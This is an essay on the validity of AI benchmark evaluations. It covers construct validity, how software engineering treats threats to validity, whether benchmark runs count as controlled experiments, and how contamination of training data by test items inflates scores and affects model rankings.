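These figures are less exact than the decimals suggest. Two experts coded the same paper in only 46 cases, and they often disagreed. Their average agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Such disagreement could easily shift a figure by several points, though it is unlikely to explain why so few papers report uncertainty. The 53.4% probably overstates good practice, since it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

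One of the review's examples shows how convenient data can distort a measurement. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore gives little evidence of how a model handles larger numbers, where language models struggle. This hardly matters for human contestants, because the competition isn't meant to test long multiplication.

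Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure nothing else, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity. They apply these to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They are more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning. A model can reason correctly and still lose the point through an arithmetic slip, so they propose letting the model answer with an expression, such as 48 / 2 + 48, and having the scoring software calculate the result.

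### An attempt to quantify construct validity

According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Kearns, one of the review's authors, attempts to quantify it for AI benchmarks in a 2025 master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

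The usual tool in psychology is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

- x is the list of one test-taker's scores on several tests.
- f is the list of underlying capabilities, which nobody can observe.
- L contains the loadings, which say how strongly each capability affects each test.
- e is error peculiar to each test, such as confusing wording.

Software estimates the loadings from many test-takers' scores. Convergent evidence is high loadings on a capability for the tests meant to measure it, and discriminant evidence is lower loadings on that capability for the other tests.

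Language models differ from people in having a known size, the number of adjustable parameters, and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns suspected that the "general ability" in earlier factor studies of language models was largely size under another name. The thesis therefore proposes a structured capabilities model, which adds a second equation:

f = w log n + ε

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much each capability grows with size, and ε is the part of each capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and levels off at 100%.

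Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language tasks. The average correlation between parts was .64, and it was still .48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Models that did well on one part tended to do well on the others, whatever their size, which makes it hard to show that the parts measure different things.

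In the first experiment, an ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with a feel for language, and keeping track of several steps, and concludes that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size. But when Kearns used the S-shaped curve and left size out, the three largest factors were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This weakens the conclusion, because the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor with little contribution from size. Including size improved the model on measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made it slightly worse on measures of fit alone.

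The second experiment tested prediction. Kearns estimated capabilities from 18 parts of the benchmark, used the weaker 80% of models to relate them to the remaining part, and then predicted how the strongest 20% would do on it. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method that doesn't allow for test-specific error and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The structured model beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 parts, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.637). The thesis offers a workable way to look for convergent and discriminant evidence, but it hasn't yet shown that the new model finds more of it than the old ones.

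### What each view lacks

Wohlin and colleagues' four kinds of validity already include construct validity, and test theory mostly adds checks that someone can carry out. The experimenter's list of threats includes mono-operation bias, for which the remedy is to use several datasets, but that remedy leaves open how results on those datasets should relate to one another. In test theory, they should agree with one another more than with results on tests of something else. Test theory also calls for a map of what the construct contains, so that a critic can point to the kinds of bug that are missing. An experimenter could adopt all of this under the existing heading of construct validity. Campbell, who introduced internal and external validity, also co-wrote the work that Messick cites for convergent and discriminant evidence. But a researcher who learns only the four headings may never hear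 of these checks.

The larger gap in the measurement view is causation. Just as an accurate thermometer doesn't show why a room is warm, a perfect measure of bug fixing wouldn't show whether A's lead came from its training data, its architecture or a longer time limit. Messick's irrelevant variance covers the time limit, at least if the claim is about the model's skill. None of Salaudeen and colleagues' five kinds of validity covers which change in training made a model better, and Kearns explicitly declines to draw causal conclusions from the factor model.

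Test theory allows for chance, but this is easy to overlook. Freiesleben and Zezulka make sample size one condition of their first inference, and Bean and colleagues include statistical comparison in their eight recommendations for construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues mention measurement error mainly as a risk to convergent validity. Someone who worked through their five kinds of validity could accept A's lead of 20 tasks without asking whether it was due to chance.

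Kearns's results show why this matters even to people who care mainly about measurement. The main objection to the first experiment is that the curve seems to have produced the effect attributed to size, which is a problem of internal validity. The objection to the second is that the improvement may be due to chance, which is a problem of conclusion validity.

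## The view that lists of validity threats do little even in software engineering

The objections to Kearns's results were useful because each identified a specific weakness in a particular experiment. Software engineering papers often have a section on threats to validity that should do the same. Some researchers in the field argue that most of these sections fail to do so, and that the familiar headings have become a formality. If they are right, AI researchers who adopt the taxonomy may gain little more than a new section in their papers. One of these critics is Per Runeson, who co-wrote the textbook that introduced the four kinds of validity to the field.

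### What award-winning papers contain

Lago, Runeson and colleagues (2024), in *Threats to Validity in Software Engineering*, examined all 91 papers that won a distinguished paper award at the International Conference on Software Engineering, a leading venue, from 2014 to 2023. They judged the treatment of threats to be shallow in 51 papers, absent in 20 and in-depth in 20. "Shallow" meant that a paper mostly listed threats that apply to any study of its type, such as the difficulty of generalising from a case study. They also counted how many papers contained each of the following:

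- a discussion of internal validity (34), external validity (29), construct validity (19) or conclusion validity (4);
- a reference to a checklist or guideline on threats (2);
- an account of what the researchers did to reduce the threats (35);
- a discussion of threats in the description of the research design (8);
- a discussion of trade-offs between threats (2);
- a set of categories that suited the type of study (29).

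The figure for conclusion validity is surprisingly low, since 51 of the papers report laboratory experiments, in which chance is a standard concern. A paper can include a sound statistical test without a paragraph on conclusion validity, so the other 87 papers didn't necessarily ignore chance. But Bean and colleagues' review suggests that many AI benchmark papers do ignore it.

Practice did not improve over the decade. Papers mentioned each kind of validity about as often in 2019–2023 as in 2014–2018. The share of papers with suitable categories fell from 39.5% (15 of 38) to 26.4% (14 of 53), but with so few papers the fall could easily be due to chance.

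The judgement of depth is the least reliable of these results. The four researchers compared their ratings on three papers, then divided up the rest and discussed only borderline cases. All four had signed an earlier position paper that made the criticisms they were testing. Their expectations could have influenced these ratings more easily than the count of papers that cite a checklist.

Older reviews found similar gaps. Feldt and Magazinius (2010), in *Validity threats in empirical software engineering research*, reviewed 43 papers from a 2009 conference and found that about 20% had no validity analysis. Siegmund, Siegmund and Apel (2015), in *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering*, reviewed 381 empirical papers from 2011 to 2013. Of these, 46% didn't explicitly mention threats, 28% discussed them without separating the kinds of validity, and 23% discussed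 each kind separately. The two reviews cover different venues, so their figures don't form a trend.

### Reviewers who want different things

Even a superficial list might be useful if reviewers could use it to reach consistent judgements. Siegmund and colleagues tested this indirectly by surveying 79 people who reviewed for or edited the field's main conferences and journals. The questionnaire, the University of Passau's *The Future of Empirical Research in Software Engineering*, asked them to imagine a study of whether programmers find functional or object-oriented programming easier to understand. These are two styles of organising code, and the study could take either of two forms:

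- To maximise internal validity, the researchers invent a language with two versions that differ as little as possible. Students use it to complete artificial tasks in a stripped-down editor.
- To maximise external validity, professional programmers fix real bugs in existing projects, using existing languages and tools.

The first design could show that the programming style caused a difference, but perhaps only for students and an invented language. In the second design, any difference might come from something else about the languages. Of the respondents, 51% favoured external validity, 20% favoured internal validity and 29% wanted a balance. One would reject the first design because it "would show no value at all" to the field, while another wrote that nobody can trust results without internal validity. Siegmund and colleagues concluded that getting a study published seemed like "a game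 of chance", since a sound paper could be rejected because it went to the wrong reviewer.

A decade later, *Views on Internal and External Validity in Empirical Software Engineering* (Mailach, Siegmund and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey with 68 reviewers and editors. None denied that there is a trade-off, and the most extreme statements had disappeared. More respondents than before pointed out that studies based on interviews or observation need other standards. Respondents still preferred external validity, though slightly less than before, and none of the changes in preference was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that opinion has not changed, because samples this small would usually miss even a shift of ten percentage points.

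In the first survey, many respondents confused external validity with realism, which is closer to ecological validity. The questionnaire may have encouraged this by describing the second design as "a practical, everyday setting", but respondents still made the same association after Mailach and colleagues removed that phrase. Several admitted to the confusion after reading a definition of ecological validity. A reviewer who shares it might accept the 12 real repositories in the comparison of models A and B as evidence that A's lead will hold elsewhere. One respondent also complained that "no one seems to know what construct validity means".

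The disagreement over priorities is less damaging to the taxonomy than it seems. Campbell and Stanley had already warned that internal and external validity often conflict, and Mailach and colleagues argue that separate terms help people discuss such conflicts precisely. But the terms don't determine how much of one kind of validity to give up for another. That depends on what the study claims, which a reviewer who always prefers external validity hasn't considered.

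### Why the sections turn out this way

*Threats to Validity in Software Engineering Research*, a 2023 position paper by Verdecchia, Engström and colleagues that Lago and her co-authors also signed, complains of "laundry lists". Researchers try to cover every type of threat for completeness, which leaves little room for the few that matter most to their study. Many also use the categories they know best, whether or not these fit. The threats in Wohlin and colleagues' textbook suit controlled experiments, but are only marginally relevant to a literature review, where a bigger danger is failing to find the relevant studies. Reviewers sometimes make things worse by asking researchers to discuss threats that have nothing to do with the study.

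Researchers also often think about threats only when they write up the results, and by then it may be too late to address them. If a team notices after the run that A had an hour per task and B had 20 minutes, it can only disclose the difference or repeat the run. Verdecchia and colleagues base their account on personal experience, but the later count supports them on this point, since only eight of the 91 papers discussed threats as part of the design.

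Researchers may also have good reasons to discuss threats to validity superficially. Lago and colleagues point out that a frank account of a study's weaknesses gives unsympathetic reviewers grounds to reject the study and takes up space that could go to the results. They advise reviewers not to punish honesty. The incentives are probably no better for a company announcing a new model, since it has a commercial interest in a high score.

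Gren (2018), in *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Behavioral Software Engineering*, puts more of the blame on researchers' training. He thinks the four categories have become a "quick fix" at the end of papers, partly because the guides to them cover too little psychological test theory. A researcher may know the heading "construct validity" without knowing about convergent and discriminant evidence. Gren would drop the categories from a paper's list of threats, but he wants researchers to use a much longer checklist throughout a project. His reason is that people tend to judge a study's methods more favourably when they like its conclusions. A fixed set of questions makes it harder to skip the inconvenient ones.

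In *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity*, Sjøberg and Bergersen give the most detailed evidence of confusion about constructs. They divided the passages on construct validity from 83 journal articles on experiments with people into 310 segments. About three-fifths of the segments were about something else, most often internal validity, and 40% of the articles named no threat to construct validity. The construct was unclear in 23% of segments and somewhat unclear in another 9%. Whenever it was unclear, the threat did not concern construct validity.

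Part of this apparent confusion comes from differing definitions. Sjøberg and Bergersen count hypothesis guessing, in which participants work out what the researcher expects, as a threat to internal validity. Cook and Campbell put it under construct validity in 1979, and Wohlin and colleagues' textbook follows their scheme. A researcher who followed the textbook correctly would therefore be counted as having misplaced the threat. The unclear constructs are harder to excuse, because a reader can't check whether a measure fits a construct that nobody has identified.

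### Explaining a choice instead of confessing a fault

Robillard, Arya and colleagues (2023) find in *Communicating Study Design Trade-offs in Software Engineering* that threat sections are often boilerplate, that fear of criticism makes the writing defensive, and that readers rarely learn why the researchers accepted a limitation. They want researchers to report each important design decision, along with the alternatives, the considerations on each side, the reasons for the choice and its implications for the findings.

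One example from Robillard and colleagues is a study of how companies lose knowledge when programmers leave, based on interviews with 27 people at three companies. A conventional threats section might list the small number of companies as a threat. They instead explain that each extra company would have required a separate research agreement, and that the study needed at least two for comparison. They also report that two of the study's four themes came up at all three companies and the other two at two companies. No theme was therefore limited to one company, and a reader learns much more about the risk from that than from the number of companies.

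The same format works for a benchmark. Suppose the team comparing A and B ran both models in a single shared harness. A conventional section might say that "the use of one harness threatens external validity", which would be true of any such comparison. With some invented results from the logs, a fuller report could look like this:

- Decision: both models ran in the same harness, with the same tools and an hour per task.
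- Alternatives: the team could have used each developer's own harness, or several shared ones.
- Considerations: if each model had its own harness, a better harness might explain A's lead. A shared harness removes that difference but may suit one model's habits better than the other's. Every additional harness would require another 1,000 attempts.
- Rationale: the claim was about the models, and the team could afford only one harness, so it kept the harness constant.
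- Implications: the harness rejected 25 of B's repairs and three of A's because they were in the wrong format. If all of these repairs were otherwise correct, B would have solved 315 tasks and A 313.

Because of the last item, the team can claim only that A did better in this harness, since the 20-task lead might be due to formatting. The team could find out by converting the 28 rejected repairs to the right format and running the tests on them, which would take far less work than another 1,000 attempts. The rationale also implies that the decision would be wrong for a company that plans to buy each model together with its developer's harness. That company should test those combinations, even though it then won't know whether the model or the harness caused any difference in results.

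This format doesn't replace the taxonomy. Robillard and colleagues still put threats to validity under the implications, and researchers can use the usual labels if they want. The format could also become boilerplate, since a team could choose a harness for convenience and invent a rationale later. A full account can take up to a page per major decision. In the example, the most valuable information is the number of rejected repairs, which the team would have found only by reading the logs, and the format helps mainly by giving the team a reason to read them.

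### Finding out whether a threat matters

*Evidence Tetris in the Pixelated World of Validity Threats* (Wyrich and Apel, 2024) argues that researchers usually choose threats by intuition and almost never cite evidence that those threats matter. Reviewers then criticise the study based on different intuitions. Earlier reviews of research on how people understand code found more than fifty categories of threat, too many for any one study to deal with.

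Wyrich and Apel suggest that a research community first collect the threats its members mention most, then gather the evidence on each one. Individual researchers can then use that evidence when they design and report a study. The first two steps are done for code comprehension. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023), which Wyrich co-wrote, assembles findings on the three most common concerns: participants' programming experience, the length of the programs and the choice of comprehension measure. Each profile separates the findings that support a suspected influence from those that don't, and rates the strength of each.

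The results were less clear-cut than researchers had assumed. Programming experience, for example, may distort the results of one study but not another. So the standard warning that "our participants were students" matters only in some studies, and a researcher needs to check the most similar earlier studies to tell which. For some threats, there wasn't enough evidence to draw any conclusion.

With this approach, a community could spend years checking the wrong threats, because the ones people mention most aren't necessarily the most harmful, as Wyrich and Apel acknowledge. Evidence about one generation of AI models may also be out of date by the time someone has compiled it. But testing a threat to a benchmark is often much cheaper than recruiting another group of programmers, and such tests can correct plausible worries. Liao and colleagues, for example, found that years of reusing test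 sets had caused little overfitting.

A list based on past concerns can also miss new ones. In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) examined 69 research tasks, such as classifying data or evaluating results, that large language models performed in 50 software engineering studies published between 2020 and 2025. They found that researchers substantially underreported threats such as the model misclassifying data, giving different answers when the prompt is reworded, or producing errors that carry over into later steps. They argue that existing validity frameworks largely assume that humans, or tools with predictable behaviour, carry out the research.

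They could relate the new threats to the established kinds of validity, which also gives the taxonomy some support. The same threat could affect several kinds, depending on where the study used the model's output. If a model labels the data, for example, its mistakes could distort the measurement of a construct, while changes in its answers between runs could make a statistical conclusion unreliable. But having these categories available didn't lead most researchers to report the threats.

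### What would count against the taxonomy

Defenders can reply that poor use of a taxonomy, such as copying a threat section from one's last paper, doesn't refute it. The critics largely agree. Verdecchia and colleagues write that checklists "are not misguiding per se", and Lago and colleagues think they can be useful to people who understand how research produces knowledge. Only two of the 91 award-winning papers cited a checklist or guideline, so the review also provides little evidence about what happens when researchers follow one closely.

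This reply is correct but incomplete. If almost nobody uses a method well after decades of textbooks and guidelines, that is a reason to doubt its practical value, even if the underlying distinctions are sound. Defenders need evidence that people who use the taxonomy make better decisions or produce findings that replicate more often.

The existing reviews can't supply this evidence because they measure what researchers wrote about threats, not whether their conclusions were right. Lago and colleagues found suitable categories in 70% of the papers with in-depth discussions, compared with 29% of those with shallow ones. But careful researchers may both choose suitable categories and discuss threats in depth, so the categories may not have caused the depth.

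An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could give several teams the same plan for a benchmark comparison, with flaws planted in it, and randomly assign some teams to work through the taxonomy's four kinds of validity. The other teams would spend the same time reviewing the plan in their own way. If the teams using the taxonomy found more of the serious flaws and made better changes to the plan, the taxonomy would be worth using. If they only produced longer lists of threats, the critics would be right that such lists do little.

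Replications would be a more realistic test, but there are few of them. Only 32 of the 381 empirical papers in Siegmund and colleagues' review reported one, and a different group repeated the work in only seven of these. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original study was flawed, since results can differ by chance or because the setting changed. A fair comparison would need many replications of studies with and without careful threat analysis, matched for sample size and subject. The proposed repairs need the same kind of test. Robillard and colleagues illustrate theirs with examples from their own research, and Wyrich and Apel so far only expect that researchers will design better studies once the evidence is available.

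## Is a benchmark run a controlled experiment?

The proposed trial of the taxonomy would be a controlled experiment because the researchers would set the treatment, assign comparable teams at random, give every team the same test, and use material that no team had seen before. A benchmark run rarely meets all of these conditions, although its fixed tasks and automatic scoring make it look similar. How many it meets depends mostly on what differs between runs.

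### What software engineers say about their own benchmarks

Software engineers, who benchmarked databases, processors and search engines long before language models existed, disagree about whether running a benchmark is an experiment. In *Benchmarking*, Sim defines a benchmark as a standard test for comparing alternatives, with a motivating comparison, a sample of tasks and a set of performance measures. Benchmarks resemble experiments because people can repeat them and compare the results directly. They also resemble case studies, which examine a real situation in depth, because researchers have little control over the setting, but Sim counts them as neither. People who run benchmarks usually test no hypothesis and leave key factors uncontrolled, so the results are a poor basis for explaining why one system did better.

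*Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research* (Hasselbring, 2021) instead calls benchmarking a form of controlled experimentation with particularly high levels of control. One example is a benchmark that measures how much Kieker, a monitoring tool, slows down the programs it monitors. Kieker's developers run the benchmark automatically on successive versions. It revealed a slowdown in version 1.7, which they later traced to a bug.

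The two accounts seem to describe different uses of benchmarks. Kieker's developers compared a program with its earlier version under the same workload, so little except the new code could explain the slowdown. Sim's examples include TREC, a competition in which research groups enter search systems that differ in many ways.

Hasselbring wanted reviewers to have a checklist for benchmarking, and one now exists in the same collection as *The General Standard*, which ACM SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery, publishes for authors and reviewers. The collection treats benchmarking as a separate method from experiments with human participants. Researchers must describe the setup well enough for others to repeat it, run the benchmark often enough to show stable results, and let systems compete without artificial limits. Of the four kinds of validity,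 they have to discuss only construct validity. The checklist doesn't cover whether a system has already been exposed to the tasks, probably because it was written with systems such as databases in mind, which can't memorise a benchmark.

### Three designs

People run AI benchmarks in at least three ways. They rank finished models, as in the comparison of A and B. They keep the model fixed and change one component around it, such as its tools. Or they score a single model against a threshold, for example when a company will adopt A only if it solves 60% of the tasks. The designs meet the conditions for an experiment to different degrees:

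| Condition | Ranking finished models | Changing one component | Scoring against a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment the researcher sets | Only the choice of model, which bundles many differences | Yes, the component | None |
| Random assignment | No, developers decide how to train each model | Unnecessary, since every item gets both conditions | None |
| Comparable units | The items are, the models may not be | Yes, the same model and items | Nothing to compare |
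| An unchanged instrument | Only if the items, scoring code and harness are the same | Yes, apart from the component | Only if it matches the version for which someone set the threshold |
| A subject new to the materials | Often unknown, and may differ between models | Often unknown, but the same in both conditions | Often unknown, and nothing cancels it out |

The second design can be better controlled than most experiments on people. A programmer who has fixed a bug with one tool already knows the fix when trying another, so researchers have to divide bugs or programmers between the tools. A model that starts each run without a record of earlier ones can attempt every bug under both conditions.

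The third design isn't an experiment, and it is hardly a benchmark by Sim's definition, since it compares no alternatives. ACM SIGSOFT, like Anglin, ties internal validity to causal claims, so internal validity doesn't apply here as long as the claim is only that A reaches 60%.

### What comes bundled with a model

Someone ranking AI systems can choose which ones to run, but not what made them different. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which presents a test for artificial agents based on animal research, describes this problem for agents that differ in both learning algorithm and training curriculum. Their scores reflect both differences, so a researcher can't attribute a better result to the algorithm alone. Animal psychologists face the same problem, and they consider an animal's earlier training before interpreting its success.

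Differences in how AI models were trained can explain a large gap in their scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have had general training but have not been tuned as assistants. For the same computing power, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models. The researchers then trained all 56 on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

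To test this explanation, the researchers also trained copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the originals. Giving both groups further practice removed the difference. Memorised test items probably don't explain the newer models' original lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no advantage in the usual format but gained one when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. Practising a type of task is legitimate, unlike training on the test itself, but it still undermines the claim that newer models learn more from the same computing power.

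### When the instrument changes

Benchmark developers often correct faulty tasks, which improves the benchmark but means that old and new scores are no longer comparable. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) re-scored GPT-4 on the old and corrected versions of a benchmark of workplace tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%, although the corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks. Comparing a newer model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's old score would therefore overstate the newer model's lead by eight points.

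An error in scoring software can also affect everyone who uses it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, found that a widely used harness marked only about 70% of a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions as correct. They worked with the harness's developers to fix the error, and warn that scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

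Changing the harness can shift a model's score by far more than the differences people use to rank models. In *ARISE*, Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) built a set of tools that helps a model trace how values move through a program. When they connected the tools to AutoCodeRover, an existing harness for repairing code, the model solved 3.6% of the tasks. They then changed how the harness passed the model's requests to the tools, and the same model solved 32.0%.

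When developers report scores from their own harnesses, the harness confounds the comparison, because the people who chose it also built the model. Readers often can't check for this. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined 41 documents, including evaluation papers and AI developers' publications, and found that only 13% reported the elicitation budget, meaning how much effort went into getting the model to perform well. The paper's two coders often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain.

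### How a model comes to have seen the test

A researcher who needs people who haven't seen a test can usually recruit some. Language models learn from huge collections of text, often including much of the public web, so the benchmark may be among their training data. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five routes by which an answer can reach a model, and the remedies for each:

- Direct contamination: the item itself is in the training data, perhaps in reworded or translated form. Keeping the items private prevents this.
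- Derivative contamination: the data contain the source from which someone wrote the item, such as the published case reports behind a private medical benchmark. Designers can control which sources they use, or write items that require several sources at once.
- Temporal contamination: the training data postdate an event that the model is supposed to predict. Designers can ask about events whose outcome was still unknown when the data collection ended.
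- Distributional contamination: the item is new, but its pattern is so familiar that the model can skip the intended reasoning. Evaluators can change names and numbers and see whether the score holds up.
- Acquired contamination: the model finds the answer during the test, for example on the web or in leftover files. Evaluators can isolate the test environment and read the logs.

This definition is broader than the usual one, which covers only training data. It also shows why a private test set isn't enough, since it blocks only the direct route. Bug-fixing tasks from public repositories are exposed to the derivative route because the programmers' fixes may have been online for years before anyone turned the bugs into a benchmark.

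### Detecting contamination

Developers with access to the training data can search it for overlap with a benchmark. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a small model for robots, describes searching for five-word sequences that also occur in benchmark questions, giving rare ones more weight. For the fine-tuning data, its developers also compared numerical representations of meaning to find reworded versions of benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check combined searches for exact matches and near-duplicates with an assessment of meaning.

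Filters that only search for matching words miss reworded test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached GPT-4's level after training on such items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports widespread semantic duplicates (items with the same meaning in different words) in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, even though the model's developers had tried hard to remove duplicates.

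Outsiders usually have only the model. They can ask it to complete a test item from its opening words, or check whether it assigns suspiciously high probability to the items' exact wording. They can also check whether it assigns higher probability to the published order of the items than to a shuffled order. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares scores across benchmarks to look for inflation after a benchmark's release. None of these methods can prove that a closed model has not seen the test items, so Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an answer in their disclosure form.

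Detecting contamination also doesn't show how much it changed the scores. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) lists the translation benchmark FLORES as contaminated for all seven open models with a result. That is a reason to distrust the scores, but they could be too high by half a point or by twenty.

### How much contamination changes scores

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect with an experiment that meets all five conditions. Singh generated 2,048 new groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a private fact that determined which was right. Nobody could work out the fact from the task. For each model and programming language, Singh trained two add-ons, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and tested both on every task. Each task therefore had an exposed and an unexposed result.

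Without exposure, the models were correct about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The larger model gained more on database queries and the smaller one gained more on Python, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct real scores. The sizes of the gains are also specific to this setup, because Singh repeated each fact 32 times in fine-tuning, and König and colleagues warn that fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for what a model retains from ordinary training. On most real benchmarks, a model could also solve some leaked items even if it had never seen them.

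Schaeffer and colleagues instead introduced the leak during the original training, by training small models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the models' scores, but around 100 brought them close to the maximum. The gains disappeared when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Singh's gains mostly survived rewording, probably because a memorised fact still answers a reworded question, whereas recalling a memorised solution may depend on the exact text that precedes it.

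In controlled experiments, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found that semantic duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. The paper recommends that evaluators always report scores on a control benchmark from the same field. If only the target score rises, the model has probably learned the benchmark rather than the broader skill.

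Evidence from released models is mixed on whether contamination changes rankings. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares four base models on 20 benchmark entries. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average, 85.17, but fell to last place, with 68.55, when it got no credit for leaked items. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a leaked item anyway. ERNIE's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 100 to 3.66, which mainly shows that nearly all the items had leaked.

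By contrast, *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared original and paraphrased items for 47 released models. Contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts and rarely changed the models' order. This is reassuring for people who use only the ranking, but comparing items with their paraphrases can miss contamination that survives rewording. In Singh's experiment, the larger model gained 10.66 points on database queries with the original wording and 10.31 on a paraphrase, so comparing the two would have revealed only about a third of a point of the gain.

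Temporal contamination may change rankings more. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on forecasting questions whose outcomes were known before the models' training data ended. The ranking of models on all 208 questions had a correlation of only 0.532 with their ranking on the 94 uncontaminated questions, where 1 would mean the same order. Some of the difference could be due to chance, because 94 questions is a small sample for ranking models.

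### When a 4-point lead becomes a 5-point deficit

Suppose the developers of the bug-fixing benchmark collect 500 fresh tasks from bugs that programmers reported and repaired after both models' training had ended. A solves 255 of them and B solves 280:

| | Original 500 | Fresh 500 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 51% | −11 points |
| B | 58% | 56% | −2 points |
| A's lead | +4 points | −5 points | −9 points |

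A's drop of 11 points may reflect harder fresh tasks as well as contamination. If the fresh tasks are equally harder for both models, B's drop of two points includes that effect too, and subtracting it from A's leaves nine points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. König and colleagues describe a study of memorisation that used it and assumed that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment.

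This assumes that the fresh tasks don't favour either model for reasons other than contamination. If that's true, contamination inflated A's original score by nine points more than B's. B may also have seen some of the original tasks, in which case A's total inflation is larger than nine points. But if the fresh tasks involve more database code, for example, and B has always been better at that, the nine points include both the effect of contamination and a real difference in skill. B would still have done better on the fresh tasks, but contamination wouldn't explain the whole reversal.

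The developers can make the assumption more plausible by taking the fresh tasks from the same 12 repositories and selecting them in the same way. They can also compare the types of bug in the two sets, or run several models that predate both sets. If one of these models also does 11 points worse on the fresh tasks, a difference between the sets becomes a more likely explanation for A's drop.

### What holding the model fixed does and doesn't remove

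Contamination is less of a problem when researchers keep the same model and change one other component. Seddik and colleagues tested their tools on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python repositories. In the SWE-agent harness, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct solved 52 tasks (17.3%) without the tools and 66 (22.0%) with them. The repairs may well be in the model's training data, but the same model made both sets of attempts, so a difference in prior exposure can't explain the 4.7-point gain.

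Another condition was something like a placebo. The model could call the main tracing tool, but the tool always returned an empty result. The model solved 19.5% of the tasks in this condition, compared with 19.0% without the tool and 21.0% with the working tool. The tool's output therefore seems to matter more than its mere availability, although these differences amount to only a few tasks.

Equal exposure doesn't guarantee that the tools would help as much on unfamiliar bugs. Suppose the model has memorised many repairs but recalls them only when it sees the right part of the code, and the tools lead it there. If all 14 additional repairs happened this way, the tools would still have caused the 4.7-point gain, but they would add nothing on new bugs. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor (the tools) depends on the level of another (the model's prior exposure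 to the bug). Exposure could also make the tools less useful, since a model that already remembers where a bug is has less need for tools that locate it.

Schaeffer and colleagues show such an interaction between contamination and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They raised the temperature without changing the trained models. Scores roughly halved for models with little contamination, but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. Someone who tested only a contaminated model would correctly conclude that temperature affects scores, but would greatly overestimate its effect on other models.

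The effect of Seddik and colleagues' tools varies. With a newer model, the gain in SWE-agent was only 0.7 points, and in AutoCodeRover, even after the repair to the connection, the tools lowered the score from 36.3% to 32.0%. Seddik and colleagues suggest that stronger models need less help with navigation and that AutoCodeRover works best with its own tools. The newer model may also have seen more of the repositories in training, which could also explain the small gain in SWE-agent. Repeating the comparison on fresh bugs would help separate these explanations.

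### Does it matter which kind of validity contamination threatens?

Seddik and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* all discuss contamination under internal validity, as does Reva Schwartz in a blog post on validity in AI evaluations. In Messick's scheme it belongs to construct validity, because it is an irrelevant influence on the score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* takes a view close to Messick's, treating contamination as a failure of measurement invariance, which means that equal scores no longer indicate equal skill. Angulo and colleagues reserve the term "construct-validity failure" for distributional contamination, which they think changes what the score measures. The interaction in the tool experiment would threaten external validity, because the effect is real but may not hold for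 unfamiliar bugs.

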